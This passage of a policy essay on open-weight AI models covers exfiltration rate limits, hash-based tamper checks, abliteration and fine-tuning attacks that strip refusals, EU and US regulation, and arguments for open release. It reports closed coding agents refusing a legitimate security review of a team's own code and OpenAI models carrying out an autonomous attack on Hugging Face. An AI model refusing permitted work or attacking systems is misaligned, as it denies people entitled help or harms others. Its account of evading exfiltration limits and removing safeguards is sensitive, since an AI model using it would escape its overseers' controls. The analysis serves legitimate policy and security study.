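Model files are large, so limiting how fast servers can send them out gives the defender some time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the servers that hold it can send at most one megabyte per second, copying it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. This limit is useful against an agent as well as a human thief because it doesn't depend on recognising who is copying the file or why. It works only if the agent can't raise the limit or use another route.

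Such a limit does nothing against tampering. Someone who wants to delete refusals from a model in place needs only the refusal direction, which is a few thousand numbers, and permission to write to the model file. An integrity check can detect the change, usually with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The organisation records the hash of the version it approved. Before loading the model, the server calculates the file's hash and doesn't start if the two don't match.

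A hash detects changes to the weights but doesn't show whether the new model is safe, and authorised updates change the hash too. The check therefore needs the separate approvals for training and deployment that Irregular proposes, and the list of approved hashes has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. The check also has to cover more than the main weights file, because a LoRA add-on or a program that alters activations while the model runs leaves the original weights unchanged.

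People who download models can use the same method to check that they received the file the developer published. It won't detect faults that were already in the developer's file, and it won't stop someone from deliberately downloading a model stripped of its safety training.

### Open weights under European law

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

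EU rules exempt providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The rules apply to companies outside the EU if they offer a model there, including as a download. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2, 2026, but providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

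The duty to prevent theft is difficult to apply to open-weight models, since their developers give the weights away. The duty to assess and reduce risk matters more for these models. It covers risks from a model's use, so an assessment that ignored how easily users can remove refusals would be hard to defend.

Anyone who modifies a model has few obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a modifier counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the modifier must document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission chose a high threshold so that ordinary companies could adapt models without a heavy legal burden.

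The attacks described earlier fall far below the threshold of one third of the original training compute. Each attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so each attack used about 0.06% of the original amount and would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach a third. Abliteration involves no training.

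According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), if the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If a high-end chip costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a modifier would have to spend about $7 million to cross the threshold. Most of the budget range that Wallace and colleagues had in mind for a well-funded attacker is below that.

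The computing used to modify a model is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's safety changes. A rule based on the effect, such as whether the modified model still refuses a standard set of requests, would cover abliteration. It would also cover thousands of hobbyists and researchers, and authorities would struggle to enforce it against people who publish anonymously. Other laws still apply to what people do with a model whose safeguards have been removed.

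### American testing and proposals

The United States has no comparable law for general-purpose models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, including Chinese ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks. CAISI finished the assessment on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights, so the findings could help defenders prepare but could not affect the release.

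In early December 2026, Congress was considering several proposals, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval before release suits open-weight models because no later order could recall the copies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is hard to decide how far that liability should extend to a model that a stranger has retrained. Full liability might end open release by American companies, but without any liability, developers would have little financial reason to make tampering harder.

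The government has more direct control over hosted models, as it showed in June 2026 when it restricted exports of Claude Fable 5. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, calls this an effective ban. Z.ai rolled out GLM-5.2 while the industry was still reacting to the restrictions. Restricting a closed American model can therefore push users towards an open foreign one that no American agency can shut down.

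### The case for open release

Access to a model's weights lets people do more than remove its refusals. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their work and keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, who considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. If a few companies control all the capable models, they decide who may use them and for what.

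Safety research also benefits from open-weight releases. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. TamperBench, the discovery of the refusal direction and most of the work on tamper resistance needed models whose weights outsiders could change. Without such models, only developers could have found out how fragile safety training is.

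On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself because closed models failed to help.

Andrew Ng's team then had a similar experience when it wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent it had written. Claude Code running on Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol both refused. One stopped work early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, and says several corporate security officers have made the same complaint.

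OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker looking for a way into it could send the same request, and the code wouldn't show who sent it. A provider can reduce this problem by verifying its customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of finding and exploiting flaws. Registration would help an established company more than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, and it takes time that a company under attack may not have. Defenders and attackers alike can use an open-weight model immediately.

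Some security writers think the effort to restrict access to dangerous models has already failed. A *Lawfare* column calls keeping them from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues for better defences instead. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, lends this view some support by reporting the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank during 2026. If open models are only months behind, restricting closed models won't delay attackers for longer than that.

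People disagree about how much harm open models have done so far. Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April 2026. A wave of critical software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and says "fine" may understate the disruption. One of Lambert's examples is a website, built by the research group Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. After finding the flaw, a real attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site.

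The October wave of disclosed flaws doesn't settle the argument, because more disclosures can mean that attackers are finding more flaws, that defenders are, or both. Defenders use open models too. Reporting and repairing a flaw also improves security, provided that users install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw.

A staged release gives developers and defenders time to act before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers first offer partial access, so that they can watch how people use the model and change their plans before publishing the weights. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and has not published its weights. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it. Two weeks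 is enough to find serious software flaws using a model like this, since one Anthropic researcher needed only a day with GLM-5.3 to find several in a popular browser. It is much less clear that two weeks is enough to repair such flaws and get the repairs onto people's machines.
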